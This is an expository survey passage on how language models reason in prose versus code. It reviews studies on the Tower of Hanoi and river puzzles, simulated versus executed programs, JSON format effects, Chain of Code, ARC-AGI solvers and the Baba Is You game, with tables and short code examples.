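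A model may also continue its written solution after making an error. *BeyondBench*, a 2025 collection of reasoning tests, includes an attempt by Qwen3-4B, a small model, at the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. The model makes an illegal move at step 23, then writes 40 more steps in the same confident format. At step 63, it writes that all the disks have reached the last peg. Seven disks need at least 127 moves, and 63 is the minimum for six.

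### Limits on the length of an answer

Critics soon argued that the models had run out of tokens rather than failed to reason. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, estimates that each move takes about ten tokens. At that rate, listing the moves for 13 disks would exceed the 64,000-token limit for Claude and DeepSeek-R1.

The token limit could explain failures on the largest puzzles, but not the collapse itself, which began at seven or eight disks. A full solution for eight disks would take about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before they reached the limit and suggests that they chose to stop early. In one example from another user's test, a model writes that the pattern continues and that it will stop "to avoid making this too long".

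Some answers may have ended this way, but many contained wrong moves. In their reply, Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first error typically came at around move 40 of 255. They removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised version of the paper. To test whether random variation was causing the errors, they also had DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely next token, but its accuracy still collapsed.

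*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection more directly with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. No single answer had to be long, yet the model still failed consistently at about eight disks. The average number of tokens per request also fell once the puzzle was too hard. The exact threshold is uncertain because the paper tested only one model, with ten attempts at each size, but the limit on output can't be the whole explanation.

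They also had two copies of the model take turns making moves. This worked worse, with trouble starting at four disks, but the copies didn't write less as the puzzle grew. In most attempts, the copies made legal moves back and forth without reaching the goal.

Traces do not always get shorter on hard problems. In Amonkar and colleagues' 2026 study of scheduling and logic puzzles, reasoning models did much more solving in prose on the larger problems in two of the four tasks.

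### Unsolvable river crossings

A second objection concerned the river puzzle, in which each actor has an agent and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is there too. Lawsen correctly pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people. The original experiments included such puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs. They argue that their conclusion still holds because the models mostly failed even with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 crossings to solve. The same models could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine how hard a puzzle is.

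When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable river-crossing puzzles, it reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This takes almost 200 crossings, but a simple routine works: two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the next pair joins them. The model did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where there are few solutions and no such routine. A larger problem is therefore harder only if the added steps are difficult to get right. Petty and colleagues had the advantage of knowing how the required work grows for strings and grammars.

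### Letting the models write a program

The critics' other main objection was that nobody would solve a large Tower of Hanoi by writing out every move. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a program in the language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise figure. In Python, the whole program can be this short:

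```python
def hanoi(n, start, spare, goal):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
        print("disk", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, start, goal)
```

To move *n* disks, the program first moves all but the largest onto the spare peg, then the largest, and then the others on top of it. The program is the same length for three disks as for 15, even though 15 disks need 32,767 moves.

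Shojaee and colleagues reply that they were testing whether models could carry out logical steps, not whether models could get the answer. Programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without working anything out. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it means the experiment doesn't show whether a model that fails to write out 255 moves could write a correct program to generate them.

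Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, gave models a Python interpreter or a scratchpad for keeping notes between answers. With these tools, reasoning models also improved considerably on the river and block puzzles, although they still could not solve some problems.

Khan and colleagues found that a tool didn't make up for a bad plan. Without tools, o4-mini sometimes declared solvable river puzzles "logically impossible". With Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o solved puzzles of up to five pairs, usually with a program that searched through the possible crossings. Such a search would have taken too long for 20 pairs and a boat for four, so each model needed a more efficient method. Both started with a faulty one. GPT-4o ran its program and presented the resulting moves, which broke the rules. o4-mini simulated the crossings in its program, found the error and switched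 to a method that worked.

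## Experiments that separate writing code from running it

When a model is given a Python interpreter for the river puzzles, it writes its solution as a program instead of prose, and a computer carries out the steps. If accuracy rises, either change could be the reason. Tong and colleagues (ICML 2026) separated the two by adding a middle condition in which the model writes a program and then works out the output itself.

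### Prose, simulated execution and Python

In the prose condition, the prompt forbids code and the model reasons to an answer in words. In the simulated condition, the model writes a Python program, works through what the program would do and gives the result, all in one response. In the Python condition, the researchers run that same program in Python. The first two conditions differ in whether the model writes a program, and the last two differ only in whether the model or Python executes it.

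The 40 tasks include arithmetic with long numbers, sorting, finding shortest paths and solving the traveling salesman problem. They contain 1,113 problems in total. Each of six models tried every problem three times, which makes 20,034 comparisons of the three conditions. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mixtral 8x22B and Codestral, a model for writing code. None was among the strongest models of 2026.

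| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Prose | 17.21% |
| Program, simulated by the model | 17.37% |
| Same program, run in Python | 48.84% |

Writing a program without running it (simulation) made almost no difference to scores. The gap between simulation and prose was 0.15 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to +0.61). Running the program added 31.47 points (29.20 to 33.71). The pattern held for each model. Simulation scored between 1.2 points below prose (GPT-4o-mini) and 0.8 points above it (Codestral), and running the program in Python scored more than 23 points above simulation.

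### Why running the program helped

For the last two methods, Tong and colleagues report that Python was right and the simulation wrong in 33.08% of attempts, and the reverse in 1.61%. The other two figures in this table follow from the overall scores.

| | Python right | Python wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulation right** | 15.76% | 1.61% |
| **Simulation wrong** | 33.08% | 49.55% |

Even when a program was correct, the model predicted its output wrongly about two-thirds of the time. We would expect this if small mistakes add up over many steps, as they can in the Tower of Hanoi.

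A model that simulates a program could notice a bug and still give the right answer, which Python cannot do. The models rarely did this. The 1.61% is an upper limit on how often it happened, because a model could also have reached the right answer by ignoring its program and working from the question.

Just over half of the programs failed when Python ran them. Of the failed programs that the researchers classified, 70% ran normally but returned a wrong answer. The rest contained syntax errors, crashed or took too long. Most of these failures therefore came from errors in the program's logic or in the translation step.

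### Harder problems and different tasks

For some tasks, the researchers could make problems harder by adding digits to the numbers or rows to a table. In their charts, accuracy fell in prose and in simulation as problems grew, while accuracy with Python stayed well above both. This agrees with early results from Gao and colleagues, in which programs lost much less accuracy than prose when the numbers got larger.

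The results also varied with the type of task. An appendix groups the tasks by how quickly the work grows with the size of the input. For "quadratic" tasks, doubling the input roughly quadruples the work. "NP-hard" problems, such as finding a salesman's shortest route through a set of cities, have no known method that stays fast as the input grows, though a computer can easily solve small ones.

| Type of task | Problems | Prose | Simulated | Python |
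|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic arithmetic | 180 | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| Binary search | 35 | 22.4% | 28.6% | 32.9% |
| Linear | 135 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Quadratic | 297 | 10.3% | 10.5% | 38.9% |
| NP-hard | 360 | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |
| Ten other tasks | 106 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Problems classed as NP-hard accounted for more than half of the total gain from running code. The programs for these problems could use PuLP, a library that passes a problem to a ready-made optimizer. A program can call the optimizer in one line, but a model simulating that line has to find the best solution itself. So part of the 31-point advantage may come from the libraries rather than from careful execution of the model's own steps.

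No model solved any of the ten tasks in the last row by any method. This is odd because the tasks include sorting, which Python can do with a single command. The paper doesn't explain the zeros, but perhaps the programs returned their answers in a form that the scoring did not accept. Removing these tasks would raise all three averages without changing their order.

### The results for stronger models

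Tong and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 350 of the problems and report that Python still scored highest. But the scores for the three methods are based on different numbers of answers, apparently because the researchers left out answers their software could not read. These omissions matter a great deal for Opus. The lower half of the table counts every missing answer as wrong.

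| | Prose | Simulated | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| **As reported** | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% (149 of 350) | 41.4% (145 of 350) | 54.0% (175 of 324) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% (174 of 330) | 73.4% (116 of 158) | 77.5% (107 of 138) |
| **Out of all 350** | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.7% | 33.1% | 30.6% |

Running the code helped GPT-5.4 whether unreadable answers were left out or counted as wrong, though much less than it helped the older models. For Opus, the order of the methods reverses between the two counts. Neither count is fair to Opus, since an unreadable answer may have been correct and the readable ones may have come from easier problems. The same doubt applies to Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model. It scored 47.7% in both prose and simulation. With Python it scored 56.0%, or 45.4% if missing answers count as wrong.

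The main finding is therefore well supported for small and older models. It is still unclear how much current models gain from running code on such tasks, because they make fewer mistakes when they simulate a program.

### A mathematical argument that code loses nothing

Tong and colleagues also argue theoretically that writing code should be no worse than writing prose. They imagine each piece of reasoning as a list of numbers. Some of the numbers represent what determines the answer, such as the rule for filling in a table and its starting values. The others represent surface features, such as variable names or word choice.

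The assumptions are that code and prose have the same core, that prose has all the surface variation of code plus some more, because people can phrase an idea in many ways, and that this extra variation is unrelated to the answer. A simple predictor estimates the answer as a weighted sum of the numbers representing the core and surface features. Its expected squared error has two parts, one from the core and one from any weight it puts on surface features.

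With a single surface feature, the second part of the expected error is *v*² × *s*, where *v* is the feature's weight and *s* is its variance. Suppose the weight is 0.5 and the variance is 1 in code and 3 in prose. This part is then 0.25 for code and 0.75 for prose. If the weight is zero, it is zero for both. The part from the core is the same for code and prose, so the expected error with code is never larger than with prose, whatever the weights.

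The proof is sound, but its conclusion that code cannot do worse than prose follows almost directly from the assumption that prose contains nothing useful that code lacks. The proof also does not account for how hard it is for a model to get the core right. In the date puzzle from the GPT Code Interpreter study, GPT-4o's program did not use the date in the question, so its code and prose did not share a core. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may fail when code omits relevant information, and that language models are not linear predictors.

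The researchers therefore also tested the idea on real models. Each model translated its own programs into prose, then received a question alone, with its original prose reasoning, or with the translation. If code had lost something important, the translation should have helped less than the original prose, but they found no statistically significant difference between the two.

In the appendix, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39.0% with the question alone, 56.5% with its original prose and 52.0% with the translation. When the translator saw fewer examples, the translation scored about 6 to 13 points below the original. Some of the loss may come from poor translation, but these figures don't show that the two kinds of reasoning are equally useful.

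### Restricting models to code or comments

Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, restricted how newer models could reason. They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on GSM8K and on two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT. Instructions in the system prompt set five conditions:

- code only, with the answer taken from the program's output
- comments only, with no executable code
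- both code and comments
- no reasoning, just the answer
- ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning.

The researchers recorded how many tokens each model used in each condition, then repeated the test with limits of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of that number. They report results from these shorter runs for AIME.

When models could write unlimited comments, they did at least as well as with an ordinary chain of thought in most combinations of model and dataset. Gemini, for example, solved every GSM8K problem with comments and 89% with a chain of thought. Removing all written reasoning lowered scores most on the hardest problems. On HMMT, three of the models scored between 3% and 10% without it, though Gemini scored 50%.

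Tighter limits affected the models differently. At 30% of its usual tokens, Gemini solved 43% of the AIME problems with code and none with comments. Grok solved 90% with either. GPT-5.1 solved between 10% and 27%, depending on the condition. Under a limit, no model did best with both code and comments, and Grok solved 80% with both.

Some models did worse with a shortened chain of thought than with none. DeepSeek solved 17% of the AIME problems with half its usual reasoning, but 53% when it gave only an answer. Su and colleagues suggest that unfinished reasoning misleads the model. A simpler possibility is that the model ran out of tokens before stating an answer.

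They also suggest that code survives shortening better because an unfinished loop still conveys what the program was meant to do. That doesn't fit their scoring, because the answer had to come from running the program, and Python normally rejects a program that stops mid-statement. More likely, the successful programs were short enough to finish, and the limit cut only the text around them or forced the model to be brief.

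The study has other weaknesses. Each token limit is a percentage of the tokens the model used in that condition, so 30% may allow many more tokens for code than for comments. The paper gives neither the token counts nor confidence intervals. The AIME scores it gives are all consistent with a set of 30 problems. If there were 30, Grok's drop from 90% to 80% was three problems, and Gemini's gap between 43% and zero was 13, which is harder to attribute to chance.

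It is also unclear whether the models kept to the conditions. DeepSeek scored 53% when told not to reason, and it wasn't guessing, because AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999. It may have remembered the answers or reasoned despite the instruction. Su and colleagues don't report checking for either, or checking whether the programs in the code condition computed their answers or hard-coded them.

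Most importantly, only the code condition includes running the program. A better score with code could therefore come from Python doing the arithmetic. The simulated condition in Tong and colleagues' study removes this confound.

### Comments as working space

A model asked for code alone may reason in comments because it has nowhere else to do so. Writing out steps usually helps, for the reasons given in the first section, and comments are the only part of a program where the model can write ordinary sentences. If so, the comments don't mean that the model prefers prose to code.

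In *Broken Chains*, models without token limits reasoned in code comments about as well as in ordinary text. These results don't show that models use comments to reason when asked for a program.

Models can become less accurate when they have no room to reason before answering. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 100 hard competition problems and forced it to submit each answer through a function call, a structured message that other software can read. The model wrote no reasoning before the call and got 10% right, compared with 60% when it could write freely. When the function was optional, the model used it for only eight problems and scored 57%. A model forced to submit a program instead could still reason in the program's comments.

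More text before the code doesn't always help. In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) started programming problems with a comment telling the model to think step by step. They tested several versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. The base versions were trained only to continue text, while the instruction-tuned ones were also trained to follow requests.

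| HumanEval, problems solved | Without the comment | With the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 1.5 billion parameters | 9.8% | 23.2% |
| Base, 14 billion | 15.9% | 44.5% |
| Instruction-tuned, 1.5 billion | 64.6% | 49.4% |
| Instruction-tuned, 7 billion | 84.1% | 83.5% |
| Instruction-tuned, 14 billion | 84.1% | 86.6% |

The comment helped the base models a lot. Extra working space can't explain the smallest model's improvement, because its answers shortened from an average of 317 tokens to 253. Ghoshal and colleagues think the model treated the comment as documentation of the kind that often comes before a finished function.

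The smallest instruction-tuned model wrote more, 339 tokens instead of 227, and scored lower. Some answers hit the 512-token limit before finishing the code, and all of those failed. Accuracy also fell among the answers that fit within the limit, by 14 points according to the paper, though the overall scores imply a fall closer to 11. For the two larger instruction-tuned models, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

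Together with the finding in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* that discouraging comments improved results, this suggests that comments help only if the model still writes a good program after them. Comments may matter less for reasoning models, which can work through the problem in their traces. Researchers could test this directly by asking models for programs with comments allowed or forbidden, and with or without room to reason beforehand. If models use comments to reason, they should write fewer of them when they can reason beforehand.

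### Whether a required format restricts reasoning

Another explanation is that writing code makes reasoning harder, because the model has to fit its reasoning into a strict form. Chen and colleagues proposed this after some of GPT-4o's scores fell when they told it to use code. Most of the evidence comes from a dispute about JSON, a format that stores data in labelled fields for software to read.

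The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K and joining the last letters of several words. The models answered in ordinary text, followed instructions to use JSON or a similar format, or used a "JSON mode" that makes the output valid JSON. Stricter formats generally worsened results on reasoning but often improved them on classification, where the model only has to choose a label.

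One cause was the order of the fields. On the last-letter task, every GPT-3.5 response in JSON mode looked something like this:

```json
{"answer": "NRDN", "reason": "The last letters are ..."}
```

A model writes from left to right, so it had answered before it began to explain. The problem was the lack of space to reason before answering, and putting the "reason" field first would have restored that space.

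Some of the other losses came from output that software couldn't read. When the prompt specified the JSON fields, Claude 3 Haiku's score on GSM8K fell from 86.5% to 23.4%. But the paper also reports that about 60% of its JSON answers on that dataset were invalid, which could explain almost the whole drop. GPT-3.5 fell from 76.0% to 49.3% with hardly any invalid answers, so in its case the format or the prompt must have affected the answers themselves.

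The company .txt, which makes software for enforcing output formats, published a reply by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt pointed out that the prompts for text and JSON were not equivalent. One JSON prompt told the model that it "must use the tool" without mentioning JSON or naming a tool. He reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and structured output scored slightly higher on all three, for example 78% to 77% on GSM8K.

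This is a fair criticism, but the rerun covers one small model. For the last-letter task, Kurt also compared JSON that the software enforced with JSON that the prompt only requested, which tests whether enforcement does harm, not whether JSON is worse than prose. His best prose result was lower than both JSON results, though it came from a different prompt. A later blog post, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, accepts the reply for Llama 3 8B but concludes that the problem can be real.

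### Tests of the format effect in 2026

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it by blocking any token that would break the format's rules. They tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles, with reasoning traces turned off. For the six models with freely available weights, requesting a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy on average when the prompt only requested the format.

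Fan found a much larger effect for the same Claude model. On the hardest problems from the MATH collection, it scored 88.7% with a chain of thought and 52.5% in JSON. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% both ways. On GSM8K, no model's scores differed by more than four points.

The two studies used different problems and set different requirements. Fan's JSON format had separate fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. Much of Haiku's drop in score came from answers cut off at the token limit. When a prompt asked for the same content in prose, Haiku scored 80.7%, so the length of the instructions explains only a small part of the drop. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even when allowed four times as many tokens.

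Fan argues that formatting competes with reasoning when a model is near the limit of what it can do. This would explain why JSON did more harm on hard problems, and it parallels the claim about code and difficulty. But Fan doesn't directly measure how close each model is to its limit. Haiku and Sonnet had almost the same accuracy without JSON, so accuracy alone could not have predicted which of them JSON would harm.

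Researchers still disagree about the effects of enforcing a format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcement lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by about 25 points but Qwen3 8B's by only about one. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that enforcement improved results as long as the prompt matched the enforced format.

Researchers agree more on the remedy, which is to let the model reason first and format the answer afterwards. Tam and colleagues found that this worked nearly as well as ordinary text for most models. Lee and colleagues used it to recover most of the lost accuracy, and in Fan's test it raised Haiku's score from 54% to 82%.

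These results apply to code only by analogy, because a JSON field can hold any sentence, while a line of Python has to run. The study by Tong and colleagues is more relevant, and it found no loss from writing code. However, its models could still reason about their programs in prose. It also required JSON in all three conditions, which may have made the prose answers worse too. Two of its six models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, are the ones that lost most in Fan's tests. Its tasks were all algorithms, which suit code unusually well.

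### Programs that mix Python with the model's judgement

Code is more of a restriction when a step has no obvious program. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Code*, dealt with this by letting a model write lines that Python can't run. One of their examples asks how many fruits are in a list of objects. A program for it might look like this:

```python
things = {"orange": 1, "violin": 1, "peach": 2,
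          "apple": 1, "pepper": 1, "plum": 3}
count = 0
for thing in things:
    if is_fruit(thing):
        count = count + things[thing]
```

`is_fruit` is undefined, so Python would normally stop with an error. In this method, when a line causes such an error, the language model predicts the line's result and Python continues with the updated variables. Here the model classifies what counts as a fruit and Python does the addition, which gives 7.

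Li and colleagues tested the method on 23 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection, some about language and some about calculation. They used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prose reasoning | 72% |
| Python only | 48% |
| Simulated execution only | 57% |
| Simulated execution, writing out the variables | 63% |
| Python, with the model handling lines that fail | 84% |

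Python alone did badly partly because the model had written its programs for the mixed method, so many contained lines like `is_fruit(thing)` that Python could not run. The score therefore isn't a fair measure of what the model could have done with ordinary code.

Simulated execution also scored well below prose, unlike in Tong and colleagues' study. The difference may come from the older model or from the tasks, many of which depend on understanding language. Either way, the finding that writing reasoning as code doesn't lower accuracy may not extend beyond algorithmic tasks.

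Having the model execute some steps and Python execute others also weakens the guarantee that comes with running a program. If the model decides that a pepper is a fruit, as a botanist would, Python will add it to the total correctly and return 8.

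## From Python to English on the ARC-AGI puzzles

A line like `is_fruit(thing)` leaves one step of a program to the model's judgement. In September 2025, Jeremy Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* described a system that goes much further. His earlier system for solving visual puzzles had a model write Python functions. In the new one, the model writes instructions in English, and other copies of the model carry them out. Berman switched to English because he thought Python was the wrong form for the harder puzzles. Since the model didn't make that choice, it doesn't show what models prefer.

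### What an ARC puzzle looks like

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test how well a system learns something new from very few examples. Each puzzle typically has two to five pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns each input grid into its output, then apply it to a new test grid. ARC-AGI-1 is the original collection, and ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, is a harder one. A solver can submit two answers for each test grid, and only one needs to be right.

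This invented puzzle is much simpler than a real one. The digits stand for colours, and 0 is an empty cell.

```
Example 1                Example 2                Test
1 0 2 0 0    1 0 2 0 1   0 3 2 0 0    0 3 2 3 0   0 0 4 3 0
0 1 2 0 0 -> 0 1 2 1 0   3 3 2 0 0 -> 3 3 2 3 3   0 0 4 3 3
1 1 2 0 0    1 1 2 1 1   0 0 2 0 0    0 0 2 0 0   0 0 4 0 3
```

In both examples, a red line (2) runs down the middle, and the pattern on its left is mirrored on its right. In the test grid, the line is yellow (4) and the pattern is on the right. Most people would still mirror the pattern, which makes the first row `0 3 4 3 0`. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a real puzzle with a similar surprise, in which every example has a red dividing line, but one test grid has a yellow line and another has a green one.

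Here are two Python functions for the invented puzzle. In Python, `row[::-1]` is the row in reverse order.

```python
def first_rule(grid):
    result = []
    for row in grid:
        line = row.index(2)
        left = row[:line]
        result.append(left + [2] + left[::-1])
    return result

def second_rule(grid):
    result = []
    for row in grid:
        pairs = zip(row, row[::-1])
        result.append([max(a, b) for a, b in pairs])
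    return result
```

`first_rule` and `second_rule` both give the right output for both examples. On the test grid, `first_rule` stops with an error because it looks for a red line. `second_rule` compares each cell with the one opposite and keeps the larger number, which gives the right answer here but would fail if the line were off-centre. The English instruction "copy the pattern in mirror image onto the empty side of the line" covers all of these cases, as long as whoever follows it can identify the line and the pattern.

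### Berman's two systems

Berman had taken first place on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 with Python. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, he explains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a batch of functions, and his system ran them on the example pairs and put the best ones into the prompts for the next batch. The model wrote up to 500 functions for each puzzle. According to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the competition, the system scored 53.6%, while the model alone scored 14%.

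He gives two advantages of Python functions: they always return the same output for the same input, and he could test them. But he writes that this strategy "hits a wall" on ARC-AGI-2. In his view, many of its rules depend on context and on recognising subtle patterns, and Python versions would be long and break easily.

His English system works in much the same way. Grok-4, a reasoning model from xAI, first writes 30 sets of instructions for a puzzle. Another copy of the model applies each set to every example input as if it were the test grid. The system compares the results with the correct outputs and gives partial credit for correct cells. If no set solves all the examples, the model revises each of the five best after seeing where that set's output was wrong. If this also fails, the model sees the five best sets together and writes five new ones that combine their strengths, for a maximum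 of 40 sets.

The new system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 per puzzle, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, for which Berman gives no cost. The previous best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 25%, and the best model alone scored 16%. By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 88.1% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to Imbue, and Confluence Labs claimed 97.9% for a system that writes programs.

### Whether English made the difference

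Berman's explanation is that some rules are easier to state in words than in code. His scores don't test this, because when he switched from Python to English he also switched from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Grok-4, a far stronger model.

Eric Pang's system is a better comparison. It was built at about the same time and also used Grok-4, but it wrote Python. ARC Prize (2025) describes both systems as loops that generate candidate rules, check them against the examples and refine them. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, gives Pang's score on ARC-AGI-1 as 77.1%, only 2.5 points below Berman's. Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, reports that both scored in the high 20s on ARC-AGI-2. Pang's system cost $3.97 per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and Kellogg describes Berman's as more expensive.

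Any advantage from English was small, and the two systems differed in other ways too. Pang's built up a library of functions it could reuse on later puzzles. Kellogg says that Berman's entry combined models from several companies, although Berman's own account mentions only Grok-4.

Imbue, an AI company, came closer to a direct test. Its system also evolves Python functions, and its researchers tried evolving English rules instead. They saw no significant improvement, and the cost rose considerably, but they don't publish the scores. In their final system, the model describes the rule in English before it writes the function. The researchers suspect that this helps because ordinary language is closer to how people see the grids.

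| Public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | Model alone | With evolved Python | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | $2.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | $2.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | $8.71 |

The strongest model's Python functions solved about 95% of the puzzles, so Python can express nearly all of these rules, at least well enough to solve the test grids. Some of the models may have seen similar puzzles in training. ARC Prize reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour names for ARC's digits, although its prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. Familiarity could help a model find a rule, but it wouldn't make the rule easier to express in Python.

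This leaves a weaker version of Berman's explanation, that such functions were hard for the models of 2025 to write. *ARCANA* (2026), a newer set of grid puzzles, comes with a solver that turns each proposed rule into code because rules in English are often ambiguous or contradict themselves. But the paper acknowledges that some of its rules are hard to write as code, and suggests giving the solver ready-made grid operations.

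### Checking a rule in each form

A computer can run a Python function on three example grids almost instantly and get the same result every time. If the output is wrong, the function is wrong. Checking English instructions takes a separate model run for each example, so checking 40 sets of instructions on three examples would take up to 120 runs. This is probably one reason Imbue's costs rose when it tried English.

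The score depends on both the instructions and the model that follows them, which can make mistakes. If the model carries out a correct rule properly on 90% of grids, it will get all three examples right only 73% of the time, and the system will mark the rule as faulty the other 27% of the time. A vague instruction can also score well if the model guesses what it must have meant and produces the right grid.

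Berman's observations suggest that such mistakes were common. He has more than 100,000 reasoning traces in which models wrote obviously false instructions. A model might reason for 20 minutes, declare that an object is symmetrical when it plainly isn't, and fail to see the error even after being corrected. A copy of the same model checking the instructions could easily make the same mistake. Trelis claims that English rules were not feasible with models weaker than Grok-4, which would make sense if weaker models couldn't follow them reliably.

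However, running a function on the examples shows only that it fits them. `first_rule` passes this check perfectly. Imbue therefore bases only 90% of a function's score on the examples. Another 7% comes from a reasoning model, which judges whether the function will work on the test grids and looks for faults such as unnecessarily hard-coded colours. The last 3% rewards short functions with few constants, because Imbue found that simpler functions were slightly more likely to be right on the test grids.

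English may have an advantage here because a model that reads "the line" can apply the instruction to a yellow line as easily as to a red one, whereas `first_rule` can't adapt. The instruction's vagueness also makes it harder to check. Berman doesn't measure how often the model adapted his English rules in this way.

### When words suggest the wrong rule

Ordinary words also carry associations, which can mislead a model when a puzzle contradicts them. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, studied this with Baba Is You, a video game in which the player pushes words around the board to form rules such as WALL IS STOP or FLAG IS WIN. Breaking up WALL IS STOP lets the player walk through walls, and forming WALL IS YOU gives the player control of the walls. The researchers call a model's tendency to keep following the words' usual meanings "semantic inertia".

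They first gave models 45 situations in which the active rules conflicted with ordinary expectations, such as LAVA IS SAFE. They measured the probability a model assigned to the move the rules called for, and subtracted the probability of the move ordinary associations would suggest. A positive score means the model gave the rule-following move the higher probability. One set of prompts stated the rules in sentences and the other wrote them like code, for example `rules = {'Wall': 'You'}`, though no program ran in either case.

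| Smallest to largest model | Rules in sentences | Rules in code-like form |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million to 12 billion parameters | 0.155 to −0.112 | 0.018 to 0.180 |
| Qwen, 0.6 to 32 billion | 0.484 to 0.089 | 0.098 to 0.252 |
| Llama 3, 1 to 70 billion | −0.098 to −0.183 | 0.091 to 0.290 |

In all three families, larger models did worse with sentences and better with the code-like form. Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models have stronger associations with words like "wall", and that writing the rules as code weakens those associations. But the highest score in the table came from the smallest Qwen model, which was given sentences, so code-like rules didn't help every model.

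The researchers then had models play complete levels of three kinds: those whose rules matched ordinary expectations, those whose rules contradicted expectations, and those where the player had to change the rules along the way. The researchers tested each model both by having it list its moves directly and by having it write a program to solve the level.

In the researchers' own method, the model writes a Python function that predicts what each move will do under the current rules, and a separate planner uses the function to search for a winning sequence of moves. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write these functions, using about 600 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair had the same board but opposite rules, such as WALL IS STOP and WALL IS PASS, so the model had to read the rules to write the right function.

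| Levels completed | Ordinary rules | Contradictory rules | Changing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, moves after prose reasoning | 29% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, program | 62% | 53% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, moves | 62% | 13% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, program | 71% | 31% | 28% |
| Trained Qwen2.5-7B with planner | 93% | 76% | 62% |
| People | 96% | 82% | 78% |

Both large models in the table did better with programs. Gemini gained twice as much on contradictory levels as on ordinary ones, which fits the researchers' explanation. Qwen2.5-72B gained 33 points on both kinds, so its gain can't come mainly from suppressing misleading associations. A program can also keep track of the board and search for a route, which helps whatever the rules are.

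Larger models also didn't do worse when they played whole levels. With prose reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B completed 20% of the contradictory levels and the 7-billion-parameter version completed 7%. Xu and colleagues say that other large models did only slightly better than smaller ones. They treat this as support for their claim, even though the larger models still did better.

Writing code alone didn't remove the old associations. The small model completed 76% of the contradictory levels when the researchers emphasized opposite rules in its training, but 60% without that emphasis. A model that associates walls with blocking the player can write this association into its function, which is an error in the translation step. The trained model also leads the others partly because only it was trained on this game.

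These results are consistent with Berman's reasons for choosing English. In Baba Is You, the rules are on the board in a fixed form and each word has an exact effect, so the rules are easy to turn into code. An ARC solver has to discover the rule first and decide what counts as a line, an object or a pattern.

### Combining text, images and code

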